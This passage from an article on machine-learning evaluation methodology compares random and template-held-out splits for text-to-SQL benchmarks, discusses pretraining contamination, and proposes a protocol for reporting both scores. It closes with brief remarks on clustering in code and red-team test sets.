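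The template splits of GeoQuery and Spider agreed at 0.74, above this average. But GeoQuery's standard split agreed with Spider's template split even more closely, at 0.84. T5 and BART lead on all three splits, which probably explains much of the agreement. The comparison therefore shows that pretraining helps, but not that the splits could rank similar pretrained models.

Agreement between splits also depended on the source of the data. It averaged 0.54 between splits of human-written datasets, 0.22 between splits of artificial datasets, and 0.19 for mixed pairs. A result on SCAN is therefore weak evidence about which model will write better SQL.

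Users' questions may be harder than the test questions in any split of an existing dataset. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared scores on different splits with scores on newly collected text for seven language tasks. Random splits consistently overestimated performance on the new text. Splits designed to make training and test data as different as possible still overestimated it for four of the seven tasks. In one task, detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the model made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, 71% fewer on the deliberately different splits and 45% fewer on new text.

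None of these tasks involved queries, but the results are a reason not to treat a template-held-out score as a worst case. A new user's queries may contain new wording and new names as well as new templates, and the split controls only the templates. Søgaard and colleagues recommend using several independently collected test sets or, where that isn't feasible, several different biased splits.

### Templates already seen in pretraining

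A researcher can withhold a template from fine-tuning, but rarely from pretraining. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) make this limit explicit in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, which reviews more than 400 papers and classifies each experiment by five properties: its motivation, the type of generalisation, the type of shift between datasets, the source of that shift and the stages of training between which the shift occurs.

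A template split separates the test data from all the training data for the recurrent networks of 2018, but only from the fine-tuning data for T5. For a prompted model such as GPT-4, the relevant difference is between the pretraining data and the test data. Outsiders can't check this difference, and Hupkes and colleagues call such an unverified difference an "assumed shift".

*SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) looked for indirect signs that models had already seen well-known SQL benchmarks. GPT-5 wrote ten rewordings of each question, and the researchers ranked them by how many changes it takes to turn the original question's grammatical tree into the rewording's. A model that has memorised a question should cope with close rewordings and do worse on distant ones. The table gives the average correlation between this rank and the change in execution accuracy for six models.

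| Benchmark | Released | Average Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 |
| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 |

Accuracy fell most consistently on the oldest benchmark. These correlations measure how steadily accuracy fell, not how much. On Spider, every model lost at least 10 points on the most distant rewordings. When Llama 4 Maverick wrote the rewordings instead, three models lost 6 to 8 points.

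Longer questions did not cause the decline, and it remained when Safarzadeh and colleagues compared rewordings that shared similar proportions of words with the original. People judged over 85% of a sample of rewordings to be equivalent to the original, with no clear difference between close and distant ones. But there are only four benchmarks, and they differ in more than age. Safarzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty or annotation style could also produce the trend. The results make exposure to Spider more plausible but do not prove it.

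Every rewording in SPENCE needs the same SQL as the original question, so SPENCE does not test new templates. But it strengthens the doubt about GPT-4's score of 86% on Somov and Tutubalina's template split of Spider.

Sun and colleagues replaced words in GeoQuery, COGS and SCAN with invented strings that can't have occurred in pretraining. The pretrained models became much less accurate, while the models without pretraining did not. This could mean that familiarity had inflated the pretrained models' scores, but invented words also remove meanings that a pretrained model can legitimately use. A fairer test would use ordinary words, with a new private database and queries written after the model's training cutoff.

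If a test is meant to show whether a model can compose new queries, the researcher has to rule out that the model learned the test templates in pretraining. Such exposure doesn't matter to a company that only needs the model to use those templates with the company's own tables.

### Disclosing shared templates

Some developers split their data at random and report that the training and test sets share templates. *MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) tests language models as the software behind ticket machines in six metro systems. The model reads the local rules, calls tools for routes and fares, and returns a result the machine can display. A program generated the 955 cases from templates. Hendriks set aside 238 for testing, nearly all at random within each metro system, and states that some share a template with training cases.

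As a rough measure of the overlap, he counted the training cases with the same start and destination stations as each test case. Of the 149 test cases with both stations, 59 (40%) have no match in training. But stations are values, and a new pair can fill a template seen in training, so the 40% doesn't show how many test cases have an unseen template. Counting the templates themselves would show that, and a program that generates cases can easily record which template it used.

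The overlap could affect the main result. A fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters scored 91.3 on the automatically checked part of the benchmark, against 91.4 for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, but only the small model had trained on these templates. It had scored about 89.3 before fine-tuning, so familiarity with the templates probably explains no more than a couple of points. Reporting the score before fine-tuning, as Hendriks did, is a simple way to show how much overlap could matter.

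### A protocol for both splits

The following design produces a random-split score and a template-held-out score from the same test questions.

1. **Define the templates.** State the masking rule, merge equivalent queries, and store a template identifier with every instance. Group templates that come from the same original question into families.
2. **Hold back test questions.** Set aside a fifth of each template's instances. No model trains on them. Templates with only one instance need a separate category, since they can't appear on both sides.
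3. **Form five groups.** Keep each family together and give every group a similar mix of query lengths. Mark test queries that contain an atom absent from training, so that their scores can appear separately.
4. **Choose the settings.** Withhold one group for testing and another for validation, train on the other three, and choose settings by validation accuracy. Then retrain on all four groups outside the test group. Repeat until each group has been the test group once.
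5. **Train a reference model.** Use instances from all five groups, but the same total number of training examples. Its average score on the held-back questions is the random-split score, and its score on each group shows how difficult that group is.
6. **Run simple comparisons.** Score the template lookup baseline and the model before fine-tuning. Train every model with at least three random seeds.
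7. **Report scores by template.** Give accuracy on seen templates, on unseen templates, and for the reference model on those same unseen templates. Include execution accuracy and exact match, the number of templates, the estimate of $\rho$, and intervals computed over templates.
8. **Describe the training data.** State what is known about pretraining and which stages of training the split separates. Hupkes and colleagues provide a one-page evaluation card for this.

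With three seeds, this takes 15 final runs for the five groups and three for the reference model, plus the runs needed to choose settings. That is practical for small models. Hendriks fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on 600 examples in 27 minutes, so 18 such runs would take about eight hours. For a prompted model, the developer only has to remove the withheld templates from the bank of examples.

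### Other learned systems

The same problems arise, to varying degrees, wherever a benchmark's items come from a limited number of sources. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 repositories, Qiu found a typical within-repository correlation of only 0.03. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random still raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

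Safety tests often use many prompts built from a few templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that, with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts. If a model passes all of 1,000 independent prompts, its failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. With this much clustering, the limit is closer to 1%. Either limit applies only to prompts like those in the test, and an attacker can write a new template.

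When templates can't be withheld, changing the structure of familiar items can also be informative. De Silva and colleagues reversed the conditions in their maintenance questions so that the original answer became wrong. The leading model, which scored 73.6% on the ordinary questions, still chose the original answer 63% of the time.

Defining a template is the hardest part of the protocol to copy outside query languages. A program can find an SQL query's template by masking its values, but no comparable rule determines whether two chatbot requests have the same structure, so researchers have to group them by judgement. They can check how much the score depends on that judgement by reporting it under both a narrow and a broad grouping, just as SQL researchers can mask only the values or also the table and column names.
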